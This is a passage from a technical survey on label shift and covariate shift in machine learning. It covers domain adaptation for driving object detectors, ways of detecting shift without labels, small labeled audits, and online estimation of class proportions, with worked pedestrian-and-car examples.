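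Foggy Cityscapes can't reveal this failure, because it has the same class proportions as the clear images. At the other extreme, the target set contains no objects. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, give the example of wildlife cameras, which record many empty scenes before an animal appears. If a developer aligns all features on such images, the network may learn to give source objects the features of target background. In self-training, every pseudo-label on an empty scene is a false positive. Yu and colleagues report that existing adaptation methods often fail in this setting.

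The paper's method aligns background only with background. It also keeps the direction from the average background feature to each class of source object similar in both domains, and preserves the distances between classes that the detector learned from the source.

One dataset comes from a driving simulator. For each of 4,430 camera positions, the simulator rendered a day scene with objects, a night scene with objects and an empty night scene. This separates the effect of darkness from the effect of place more cleanly than real datasets usually do.

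### Aligning with class weights

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose reweighting the source classes before alignment. In the running example, each pedestrian counts four times and each car two thirds, so the weighted source has 40% pedestrians and the argument for a minimum error of 0.3 no longer applies. Like BBSE, they estimate the weights from the source confusion matrix, but they choose the best fit among nonnegative weights that make the class proportions sum to 1. They use these weights in both the alignment loss and the classification loss.

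This is circular, because the weights are right only if the features are stable within each class, and the alignment produces such features only if the weights are right. Even correct weights don't guarantee stable features. Suppose pedestrians and cars are equally common in both datasets, so every weight is 1. A network could give nighttime pedestrians the features of daytime cars, and nighttime cars the features of daytime pedestrians. The overall feature distributions would match perfectly, but every prediction at night would be wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment leads to stable features if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and that region is the same in both domains. Checking that the regions are the same requires target labels.

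Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, reduce this risk by using several labeled source datasets. If a developer has labeled recordings from dry days, rain and dusk, for example, training penalizes features whose distribution within a class differs between these recordings. A feature that is stable within each class across all three conditions is more likely to be stable in a fourth than one whose distribution matches only overall, though fog may still change it.

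Such features can also be used to check another adapted classifier without target labels. When two classifiers disagree about a crop, at least one is wrong. If a classifier built on stable features is wrong about at most 15% of the target crops, and the other classifier disagrees with it on 40%, the other must be wrong about at least 25%.

Relying only on stable features lowers accuracy when classes would not have been swapped anyway. Wu and colleagues note that methods that do this often aren't the top performers, because they discard many features that would help in the target domain. They therefore also propose a method that aligns the other features jointly with the stable ones, which makes swapping classes less likely.

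### Conditioning on the weather or the time of day

A car usually knows whether it is night. If the developer has labeled night crops, they can give a separate confusion matrix for the night. Suppose that the classifier finds 80% of pedestrians by day but only 50% at night, with a false alarm rate of 10% in both. On a night when 40% of the crops show pedestrians, it calls

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26%

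of them "pedestrian". The two matrices lead to different estimates:

with the daytime matrix: (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 23%

with the night-time matrix: (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 40%

The only assumption is that pedestrians and cars on this night look like those in the labeled night crops. The second estimate does not use the daytime data.

The correct estimate is also noisier. A one-point error in the 26% changes the estimate by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 points with the daytime matrix. There may also be few labeled night crops. If the recall of 0.5 comes from only 20 pedestrians, its standard error is 11 points, which alone gives the estimated share a standard error of about 11 points.

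Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, prove the matching formula for scores:

q(y|x, z) = w(y, z) p(y|x, z) / Σ_k w(k, z) p(k|x, z), with w(y, z) = q(y|z)/p(y|z)

This method applies the earlier label shift correction separately under each condition. The motivating example is a disease that becomes more common among the old and less common among the young, so that the overall rate stays the same. The street equivalent would be a source where pedestrians make up 10% of crops both by day and by night, and a target where they make up 16% by day and 4% at night. If day and night crops are equally common, the overall share is still 10%, and a correction based on it leaves a score of 0.30 unchanged. Correcting each condition separately changes the score to 0.42 by day and 0.14 at night.

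If only the number of night images changes, and the share of pedestrians at night and the share by day each stay the same, all the weights are 1. The scores then need no correction, as long as the classifier takes the time of day into account. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk stress that p(x|y) can still change here even though p(x|y, z) is stable, as in the first section's example with more dark crops.

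Their method estimates q(y|z) with EM, using a multinomial regression, a simple formula that turns z into class probabilities. This lets z be a continuous quantity such as the amount of light, so the developer doesn't need separate class proportions for every light level. They tested it on artificial data and medical records. Its advantage over label shift methods was clearest when class proportions changed within groups but not overall.

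The condition z may not be observed after training, since a car may have a clock but no instrument that measures fog. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) needs labels for z only in training. Its classifier predicts pairs of class and condition, here daytime pedestrian, night pedestrian, daytime car and night car. After calibrating the scores, the method treats the pairs as ordinary classes and uses EM to estimate how common each pair is in the target data. It corrects the scores with these proportions, then adds the daytime and night pedestrian scores to get a single score for pedestrian.

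If few training images show pedestrians at night, the classifier can do well by calling every dark crop a car, and it may learn this shortcut. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the logits during training as if all pairs of class and condition were equally common, then restore the source proportions before calibration.

The experiments used colored digits and chest X-rays, and varied how strongly the condition was associated with the class in the target. The uncorrected classifier got steadily worse as the association moved away from its training value. Classifiers trained to ignore the condition performed about equally well throughout, but the corrected classifier outperformed them. Classifiers that ignore the condition lose evidence about the class that is useful when an image is ambiguous.

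Sun and colleagues warn that the method is unlikely to help when images change for reasons other than a shift in the mix of classes and conditions. For example, if the training data contains no fog, there are no crops from which to learn a "foggy pedestrian" class. A single "fog" condition may also be too coarse, since dense fog removes far more contrast than thin fog. A developer could treat each density as its own condition, but would then have to label enough pedestrians in each.

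### Adaptation methods under both changes

*RLSbench* tested how well 13 adaptation methods work when class proportions and appearance change together. It used 14 classification datasets of images, text and tables, none of which involves object detection. The datasets already contain changes in appearance, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, or tissue images from different hospitals, but their class proportions hardly change. *RLSbench* therefore resampled the target data to randomly drawn proportions. The 56 original source-target pairs, five levels of label shift (including none) and two random draws per level gave 560 pairs in total.

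Some of the methods align features between source and target, others train on pseudo-labels, and a few adjust a small part of an already trained network to the target data. To keep the comparison fair, settings and stopping points in the benchmark were chosen using only labeled source data.

Without label shift, the adaptation methods often outperformed a network trained only on the source. Under the most severe label shift, all of them except Noisy Student, a pseudo-label method, did worse than that network on average. The theory above explains why alignment failed, but the pseudo-label methods and the small adjustments also degraded, which earlier work had not shown so broadly.

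*RLSbench* then added two steps to the existing methods:

1. Before training, resample the source so that every class is equally common. Before each pass through the data, do the same for the target, using the network's own predictions as labels.
2. After training, estimate the true target proportions with RLLS, EM or the average score, and correct the network's scores with them.

The first step gives the adaptation method two sets with roughly equal class proportions, so the method can adapt mainly to appearance. The second step restores the real proportions. Since training used equal proportions, this step multiplies each class's score by its estimated share, for example 0.4 for pedestrians and 0.6 for cars, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

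Resampling and score correction together often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large label shifts, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no label shift. Resampling helped at every strength of shift that mattered. Score correction slightly hurt three methods when the shift was small, probably because errors in the estimated proportions outweighed the benefit.

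The two simple steps also did better than methods designed for this problem, including the class-weighted alignment of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. That method improved on unweighted alignment, but under severe shift it was often still worse than no adaptation.

The label shift estimators worked fairly well here, although their assumption did not hold. On images and tables, they gave more accurate proportions with an adapted network than with one trained only on the source. Adaptation may have helped by making target error rates more similar to those in the source. On text, the unadapted network was as good or slightly better, and correcting its scores gave the best results overall. *RLSbench* cautions that success depends on how p(x|y) changes and that nobody has described this dependence mathematically.

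Applying the remedy to a detector would not be straightforward. A street image contains several objects, so sampling more images with pedestrians also adds more of the cars around them. Resampling by predicted class also can't recover pedestrians that the detector misses at night, because they have no predicted class. *RLSbench* lists self-driving among its hoped-for extensions to other applications.

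### Matching a detector's pseudo-labels to the class mix

Some methods for adapting detectors take class proportions into account. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection with Class Label Shift Weighted Local Features*, Tan, Hanselmann and colleagues (2022) weighted features by the shift in class labels. Chapman and colleagues instead used class proportions to choose pseudo-labels.

The detector uses two copies of the same network, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes an unlabeled target image, and the boxes it predicts with high confidence become pseudo-labels. The student learns to reproduce these from a distorted version of the image, while also training on labeled source images. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, which makes its predictions steadier.

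Which boxes count as confident depends on a threshold. A single threshold for all classes favors common classes, because the detector tends to give them higher scores, and training on the resulting labels reinforces this. An earlier method, LabelMatch, sets a threshold for each class so that

number of pseudo-labels = class ratio × objects per image × number of images

LabelMatch takes the class ratio from the labeled source data. If that data has 10% pedestrians and 90% cars, and the target set has 1,000 images with five objects each, LabelMatch keeps the 500 highest-scoring pedestrian boxes and the 4,500 highest-scoring car boxes as labels. If 40% of the target objects are actually pedestrians, there are only 3,000 cars, so at least 1,500 of the car labels are wrong and at least 1,500 pedestrians are not labeled as pedestrians.

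Chapman and colleagues predict the target ratio with CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image and was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For every class, they compute each source image's similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bus". They then fit two linear regressions that use these similarities to predict the number of objects of each class in the image and each class's share, respectively. For the target, they average the similarities over all unlabeled images, enter the averages into both regressions, and take the geometric mean of the two predicted ratios.

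This prediction consistently underestimated the shift, so the method squares the relative change. If the source has 10% pedestrians and the regressions predict 20%, squaring turns the twofold increase into a fourfold one, which gives 40%. The same step lowers the car share from 90% to 71%, and rescaling the two shares to sum to 100% leaves 36% pedestrians.

The method assumes that the relation between CLIP's similarities and the class ratio is the same in source and target, and doesn't need the detector's confusion matrix to be stable. This assumption is only partly true, since the constant terms of the regressions varied considerably between datasets. But on the driving data the resulting error had a correlation of 0.98 with the shift, which is why exaggerating the predicted shift helps.

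Chapman and colleagues checked the predictions on 12 pairs formed from four sets of driving images (clear, foggy, day and night), and on a video diary recorded over nine months. The squared prediction was generally three to four times closer to the true ratio than the source ratio was, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The 12 pairs reuse the same four sets, so the tests on them are not independent.

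The method also adjusts the number of objects per image. It starts at zero and raises the number in steps of 0.1 until the average score of the pseudo-labels falls below 0.6. A teacher that gives low scores on dark images therefore produces few pseudo-labels at first and more as it improves.

Chapman and colleagues tested the full method on Faster R-CNN, using Cityscapes as the source domain. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The strongest competing method was Probabilistic Teacher, which uses pseudo-labels without fixed thresholds.

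| Target images | No adaptation | LabelMatch | Probabilistic Teacher | Chapman and colleagues | Trained on labeled target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 24.8 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| BDD100K, day | 20.6 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 39.2 | 51.7 |
| BDD100K, night | 3.8 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 32.7 |

In fog, the new method matches the best rival at 47.1. The comparison slightly favors the rival, because its score is its best result, while the new method's is an average of five runs. LabelMatch already had the right class ratio for this pair, so the new method's 4.1-point gain over it must come from adjusting the number of pseudo-labels. Newer methods have since scored higher in fog.

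At night, the new method scores 4.7 points higher than Probabilistic Teacher, which Chapman and colleagues ran from its published code. But the country and camera also differ between the two datasets, so the 24.2 result reflects adaptation to all of these changes at once. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of using the class ratio from the benefit of adjusting the number of labels.

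Chapman and colleagues separated the two only for the daytime BDD100K images:

| Objects per image | Class ratio | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| From the source | From the source | 30.3 |
| Adjusted during training | From the source | 35.4 |
| Adjusted during training | Predicted with CLIP | 39.2 |
| Adjusted during training | True target ratio | 40.2 |

Adjusting the number of labels added 5.1 points, and using the predicted ratio added another 3.8. The true ratio would have added only one point more, so the predictions captured most of the available benefit. Even with the true ratio, the detector stayed 11.5 points below one trained on labeled target images, since the teacher can label the right number of pedestrians and still choose the wrong boxes.

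The results depend even more on the average score at which the method stops adding pseudo-labels. The mAP was 29.9 with this value set to 0.4, 39.2 at 0.6, 40.5 at 0.7 and 23.3 at 0.8. A developer without target labels can't measure these differences. Chapman and colleagues recommend starting at 0.6 and checking whether the number of pseudo-labels per image settles at a plausible value. This check requires at least a rough idea of how many objects the new streets contain.

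## Telling the kinds of shift apart without labels

On a foggy evening, the classifier in the running example calls 14% of the crops "pedestrian", down from 17% in the source. This fits two explanations equally well. In the first, which is the earlier example, fog has lowered recall from 0.8 to 0.5, while pedestrians still make up 10% of the crops. In the second, recall is unchanged, but fewer people are out and pedestrians make up only 5.7% of the crops:

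0.8 × 0.057 + 0.1 × 0.943 = 0.14

Combinations of the two explanations also fit, such as a recall of 0.6 with 8% pedestrians. The right response depends on which explanation is true. Lowering the pedestrian scores is right under the second explanation, but under the first, as shown earlier, it makes the classifier miss even more pedestrians.

Unlabeled data can show that p(x) has changed but not that p(y|x) has stayed the same, so it cannot by itself distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore claim too much when they write that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without target labels. *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (2025) notes the same ambiguity in astronomy, where a difference between identified and unidentified gamma-ray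 sources could come from either covariate shift or label shift.

### Testing the model's outputs

Black box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced together with BBSE, tests whether a model's outputs have the same distribution in source and target. The class proportions are unchanged exactly when the proportions of predicted classes are unchanged, provided that label shift holds, every target class occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. Under these conditions, a developer can test for a change in q(y) without target labels.

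Any standard test for comparing two samples will do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's scores in the two samples. In the running example with yes-or-no predictions, a fall from 17% to 14% is 1.9 standard errors with 1,000 crops in each sample, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. With 2,000 crops in each, it is 2.6 standard errors, which is significant.

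Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, removing some of the fives from the source data. The false alarm rate stayed at the chosen level when nothing had changed. When they removed half of the fives, the test detected the shift more often than a test that compared the images directly, and its performance improved as the classifier improved.

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, because a fixed model gives the same distribution of outputs for the same distribution of inputs. The developer can attribute the alarm to a change in class proportions only by assuming label shift. In the foggy example, the test gives the same result under either explanation.

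The test can also miss a shift, as in the earlier case where lower recall and a higher false alarm rate cancel out and the classifier still labels 17% of the crops "pedestrian". Comparing full scores makes such a coincidence less likely. But Ginsberg and colleagues point out that any summary that discards information can miss some shifts, because different input distributions can produce the same summary.

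The Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, looks for changes that may harm the model. It trains further classifiers to agree with the original one on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. Agreement takes priority, so classifying one more source example correctly counts for more than disagreeing on the whole target sample. If the new classifiers disagree much more often on target inputs than on fresh source inputs, the training data do not determine how to classify the target. Ginsberg and colleagues report that this works with as few as ten target examples. A high rate of disagreement would favor fog over a drop in pedestrian numbers as the explanation, since the new classifiers would have little room to disagree on a street with fewer but familiar-looking pedestrians. The rate would not measure how many pedestrians there are.

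### Checking whether label shift fits

Lipton and colleagues also suggest a way to check the label shift assumption. The developer estimates the class weights, applies them to the source examples, and compares the average features of the weighted source with those of the target. If the assumption holds, the two averages should differ by no more than sampling error.

With yes-or-no predictions this check cannot fail in the foggy example, as explained earlier, so it needs finer scores. Take the four score groups from the comparison of EM and BBSE, and suppose that fog moves pedestrians toward the lower groups but leaves cars where they were:

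| Score group | Pedestrians, source | Cars, source and fog | Pedestrians, fog | All crops in fog | Best fit under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 60% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Second | 20% | 9% | 30% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Third | 18% | 20% | 40% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Lowest | 2% | 70% | 10% | 64.0% | 67.5% |

The best fit, with 3.7% pedestrians, visibly differs from the data. A chi-squared test on 1,000 crops with these shares would reject label shift at the 5% level.

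A good fit is much weaker evidence. Suppose instead that fog leaves four in seven pedestrian crops unchanged and makes the other three look exactly like crops of cars. Recall again falls to 0.5. Now 10% × 4/7 = 5.7% of the target crops look like pedestrians, and 94.3% look like cars. A street with fewer pedestrians would produce the same distribution of every score and feature, so no test on unlabeled crops could tell the two cases apart, however many crops it used.

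Real fog will rarely make one class look so much like another. But if fog completely hides a pedestrian, the image as a whole looks much like one of an emptier street in the same fog.

### A method from medical imaging

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the kind of shift without target labels. They distinguish a change in prevalence, a change in the images' appearance (which they call covariate shift), and both at once. Their method combines a test that compares the model's scores for each class with one that compares image features from an encoder, a separate network trained without labels. The second test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much more similar images are within each set than between the two sets. Repeatedly shuffling images between the sets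 shows how large MMD gets by chance.

The method works as follows:

1. Run both tests on the target images and a labeled reference set. Stop if neither finds a difference, after adjusting for the number of tests.
2. Estimate the target class proportions from the model's scores.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has these proportions.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, conclude that only prevalence changed. If they still differ, appearance has changed.
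5. In the second case, compare the scores again. If they differed at first but no longer do, conclude that prevalence changed too. Otherwise conclude that only appearance changed.

The approach works only if the two tests react to different kinds of shift, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that they do. The test on scores was better at detecting changes in prevalence, but on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while the test on features detected at least 80% with any trained encoder.

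Roschewitz and colleagues used two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and PadChest), mammograms from six scanners (EMBED), and retinal photographs from three collections. They created shifts by resampling the test images and repeated each experiment 200 times. The table shows the average share of cases in which the method correctly identified the kind of shift.

| What changed | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
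| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or collection | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Share of women and prevalence, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Share of women and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |
| Collection and prevalence, retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |

Small samples and mixed shifts were the hardest cases. On EMBED, the score test had a false alarm rate somewhat above the intended 5%, which Roschewitz and colleagues attribute to small samples with very unequal class sizes.

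The weak point is step 2, which estimates prevalence with a label shift estimator. Such an estimator assumes that appearance hasn't changed, but the method is meant to test whether it has. In the foggy example, where pedestrians are still at 10%, the estimator returns 5.7%. The resampled reference set then produces 14% "pedestrian" predictions, the same as the target. The predictions now agree, but the features still differ because fog is easy to see, so the method would report a change in both prevalence and appearance when only appearance has changed. Full scores might expose the error, as in the table of four groups.

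The high accuracy in the experiments is probably due in part to how little some of the changes in appearance affected the scores. If a new mix of scanners barely changes the scores, any clear change in them is good evidence of a change in prevalence. Fog and darkness can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy, so they are likely to change its scores a lot. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in appearance can affect the scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Their experiments also varied the mix of scanners and patients within existing collections, whereas images from the first foggy day may be unlike any in the reference set.

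### Splitting the change into parts

With some target labels, a developer can measure each kind of shift separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, do this with a method called DetectShift. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the target of the logarithm of the ratio q/p. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same, and the total splits in two ways:

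KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

For the two explanations of the 14%, with the yes-or-no prediction as x, the parts are:

| Part | Fog, 10% pedestrians | Same appearance, 5.7% pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| KL(x), inputs | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| KL(y given x) | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| KL(y), class proportions | 0 | 0.012 |
| KL(x given y), appearance | 0.022 | 0 |
| Total | 0.022 | 0.012 |

The last two rows before the total distinguish the two explanations perfectly, but a developer without target labels can calculate only the first row, which is the same under both explanations.

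To estimate the parts, DetectShift trains classifiers to tell source from target examples, one using both the input and the label and another using only the input. Their odds give the ratios q/p, as in the earlier section on weighting. For classes, counts are enough. Subtraction then gives the conditional parts. When target labels are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first reducing each image to a single number with a classifier trained on unlabeled images.

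Each part has its own significance test. To test whether p(x|y) has changed, DetectShift shuffles the "source" and "target" tags among examples of the same class and checks whether the real tags give a larger divergence than the shuffled ones. This controls false alarms even when the classifiers are poor, although poor classifiers miss more shifts. The test for p(y|x) also needs a good estimate of p(y|x), or it can raise too many false alarms.

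On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, Maia Polo and colleagues created label shift by dividing the classes unevenly between source and target. Unless the shift was very small, the tests correctly found changes in everything but p(x|y). In another experiment, the target mixed two collections of handwritten digits. The tests found a change in p(x) and p(x|y) but no clear change in p(y) or p(y|x). Maia Polo and colleagues therefore weighted the source for covariate shift, which improved a simple classifier's predictions on the target.

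These experiments used thousands of labeled images, and Maia Polo and colleagues list the need for target labels as a limitation. With only a few labels, a test may fail to detect a real change in p(y|x).

Labels also help identify which shift hurts the model and in which subgroups. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) divide the performance loss into a part due to a new mix of inputs and a part due to changed outcomes for the same inputs. They test both within subgroups, because a small average loss can hide a large loss in one subgroup. For example, a detector's overall recall might barely fall while its recall for distant pedestrians drops sharply.

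### What carries over to detectors

Work on driving has mostly tried to detect shift without identifying its kind. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) uses principal component analysis to reduce day and night images from BDD100K to fewer dimensions, then calculates the MMD between them. Xu then adds artificial night images to the training set of a YOLOv5 detector and measures the MMD again. The paper defines covariate, label and concept shift, but its test uses only the images, so a large MMD could reflect darkness, emptier streets or both.

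*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores each new image by its similarity to the training images to detect any shift. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) trains a classifier to tell two sets of driving scenarios apart. If the classifier does moderately better than chance, a second stage searches for the kinds of scenario that differ. This narrows down where the change is, which helps a person guess the cause.

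A monitor that scores one image at a time is poorly suited to label shift. After a football match, for example, each pedestrian looks ordinary and only the number of pedestrians is unusual. Detecting label shift requires comparing whole batches of images, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls window-level detection.

The two tests of Roschewitz and colleagues would be easy to run on a detector, using the scores and number of boxes per image as outputs, but the resampling step is harder with whole street scenes, as noted earlier. In their mammogram data, each exam has four images, which they kept together whenever they sampled or shuffled. Frames from one drive also resemble each other, so a test that shuffles them separately would raise too many false alarms.

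### Labeling a small sample

A small labeled sample from the new conditions can settle what the unlabeled data cannot. Suppose that annotators label random foggy crops until they have 50 pedestrians, and the classifier recognizes 25 of them. The measured recall is 0.5, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.07

The old recall of 0.8 is more than four standard errors away, so fog has clearly changed the error rates. This check takes about 500 labels if pedestrians make up 10% of the crops. The same labels give the pedestrian share directly, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 10% from 5.7%.

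The choice of crops to check matters more than their number. Crops that the classifier classifies as "car" help show whether fog has lowered recall or pedestrians have become rarer. Of 200 such crops, about 12 would show missed pedestrians in the first case and about 3 in the second. Checking only crops classified as "pedestrian" yields pedestrians quickly but would not distinguish the two cases, because about 18 of 50 would show pedestrians in the first case and about 16 in the second.

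Annotators have to search whole images, because a detector draws no box around a pedestrian it misses. With 0.5 pedestrians per image, finding 50 takes about 100 images. The images should come from many streets and hours. If the 50 pedestrians stood in ten groups of five, and detection within a group had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry as much information as 23 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 0.10.

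If recall is unchanged, the developer should still check the false alarm rate before using the old confusion matrix. If either rate has changed, the new rates can replace the old ones while the fog stays similar. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) describes an estimator that combines target labels with the unlabeled data. The paper shows that under label shift, with plenty of unlabeled data, labeled source examples reduce the error at the same rate as an equal number of target labels would. The main reason to collect target labels is thus to find out whether label shift holds.

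The audit also leaves out any pedestrians whom the annotators cannot see, so labels from lidar are preferable here too.

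## Correcting a detector while conditions keep changing

A car can leave a highway, cross a shopping street and enter an unlit park within ten minutes. If a developer waits for 1,000 crops before estimating the class proportions, the estimate may be precise but describe a street the car has already left. The correction has to rely on recent images, but an estimate from too few of them is noisy.

### How much of the past to use

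In the running example, the BBSE estimate of the pedestrian share has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 independent crops and 0.02 with 1,000, assuming the developer knows the classifier's error rates exactly.

Crops from a video are far from independent, because consecutive frames show the same objects. If a camera records ten frames per second, with five objects in each frame, and each object stays in view for three seconds, one minute of video yields 3,000 crops but only 100 different objects. If the classifier's predictions for any two crops of the same object have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 crops of an object carry as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent crops. The whole minute is equivalent to about 190 independent crops, and the standard error is 0.05 instead of the 0.013 that 3,000 independent crops would give. A faster camera would hardly help, because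 at this correlation the crops of one object can't carry more information than two independent crops, however many there are.

A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate lag behind. If the pedestrian share rises steadily from 10% to 40% over five minutes, it gains 6 points a minute. An average over a window describes the middle of that window, so it lags by half the window's length:

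| Window | Noise (points) | Lag (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 15 | 15 |

The best window here is just over a minute, and even then the estimate is typically off by almost 6 points. On a long highway where nothing changes, a window this short would discard useful data. One remedy is to keep a long window and drop its older data when the class mix changes, but this requires detecting the change.

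### Sounding an alarm when the mix changes

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use a classifier's scores to detect such a change as the data arrive. Under label shift, one can calculate how much more likely a crop x is after the change than before it. With s(x) for the pedestrian score and w for the class weights,

λ(x) = w(pedestrian) s(x) + w(car) (1 − s(x))

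This is the same sum by which the score correction divides. The method multiplies these ratios together, and never lets the running product carry over a value below 1:

R_t = max(1, R_{t−1}) × λ(x_t)

It raises an alarm when R exceeds a chosen limit. Statisticians call this procedure CUSUM, for cumulative sum, because it amounts to adding up logarithms.

If the share of pedestrians rises from 10% to 40%, the weights are 4 for pedestrians and 2/3 for everything else. A crop that the classifier labels "pedestrian" has a score of 0.47 and multiplies R by 2.24, while any other crop multiplies it by 0.75. Before the match ends, 17% of crops are labeled "pedestrian", and log R falls by an average of 0.10 per crop. Afterwards, 38% are labeled "pedestrian", and log R rises by an average of 0.125 per crop. The alarm then comes after roughly 37 crops if the limit on R is 100 (log R = 4.6).

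The calculation assumes that the crops are independent. If the classifier mistook the same car for a pedestrian in six consecutive video frames, R would increase by a factor of more than 100 and set off the alarm. A developer would need to track objects from frame to frame and count each one once, or at least in far fewer frames.

The formula also requires the new class proportions, which nobody knows in advance. Evans and G'Sell therefore average the evidence over a range of possible proportions. They tested this on data from 5,720 children with fever in Vietnam, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 patients and resampled the others to simulate an outbreak that raised the dengue share to 68%. Averaging over shares from 60% to 80% worked about as well as using the true share. Using the classifier's scores gave faster alarms than using its yes-or-no predictions.

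In simulations with two classes of points in a plane, the share of one class rose from 40% to 70%. The limit allowed one false alarm every 500 observations on average. The table shows how many observations the alarm took to detect the shift, compared with a method that repeatedly tests for any change in the distribution of the scores.

| Appearance after the change | CUSUM | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
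| Unchanged | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Class averages closer together | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| Class averages equal | 184 | 92.1 |
| Class averages in reverse order | 541 | 177 |

CUSUM matches the best possible delay when label shift holds, but it degrades more when appearance also changes. In the last row, its delay is longer than the average time to a false alarm, so it is useless there. Fog could cause the same problem. If recall drops from 0.8 to 0.5 while pedestrians quadruple to 40% of the crops, the classifier labels only 26% of the crops "pedestrian". Log R then falls very slightly per crop instead of rising, so the alarm may come very late.

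### Updating the proportions crop by crop

EM can also run without a window. The simplest online version moves the current estimate a small step toward the corrected score of each new crop:

new q(y) = (1 − η) q(y) + η q(y|x)

With a step size η of 0.01 and a current share of 10%, a crop with a pedestrian score of 0.47 raises the estimate to 10.4%, and one with a score of 0.024 lowers it to 9.9%. After the match, the estimate takes about 360 independent crops to climb from 10% to 34%. A larger η speeds this up but makes the estimate noisier, which is the same trade-off as with the window length.

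*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* derives a related rule, online-FMAPLS. It represents the current estimate by m imaginary labeled examples, divided among the K classes in the estimated proportions, and updates them with each new image:

new q(y) = [m q(y) − 1 + (1 − γ) δ(y) + γ q(y|x)] / (m − K + 1)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ(y) is 1 for the class of the previous image and 0 for the others. Since nobody labels the stream, a developer would have to use the predicted class for δ. The number m equals a large constant divided by the largest current proportion. The paper shows that the estimate responds more slowly if the constant is large and drifts if it is small.

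The printed rule seems risky for a stream that runs for hours. At each step it subtracts one imaginary example from every class but adds only one new example in total. With two classes, m = 1,000 and a correct estimate of 40%, the expected next estimate is (400 − 1 + 0.4)/999, or 39.98%. This small error builds up over many crops, and a larger m slows the drift and the useful learning equally. The reported runs do settle, perhaps because they are short. Leaving out the subtraction gives the simple online EM rule above, which doesn't drift this way.

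The experiments used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with very unequal class sizes in training. In the runs below, the most common class in the test data had about 50 times as many examples as the rarest. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true class proportions, and accuracy is measured after score correction.

| Method | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet error | ImageNet accuracy |
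|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.109 | 68.5% | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| BBSE | 0.069 | 68.3% | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| FMAPLS, all images at once | 0.053 | 68.3% | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| Online-FMAPLS | 0.082 | 68.1% | 0.224 | 52.2% |

Processing the images one at a time lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-100, though, accuracy hardly depends on the choice of estimator, even where the errors differ by a factor of two. The online estimate settled after 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet. At 190 independent crops a minute, 1,500 crops would take about eight minutes. A street has far fewer classes, so a detector might need less time. But the test proportions stayed fixed within each run, so the experiments don't show how well the method tracks proportions that change.

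LEIP, the method by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, also updates the proportions after each image. With n(y) for the number of images counted as class y so far and N for their total, it corrects the next image's scores by

q(y|x) ∝ [n(y)/N] / p(y) × p(y|x)

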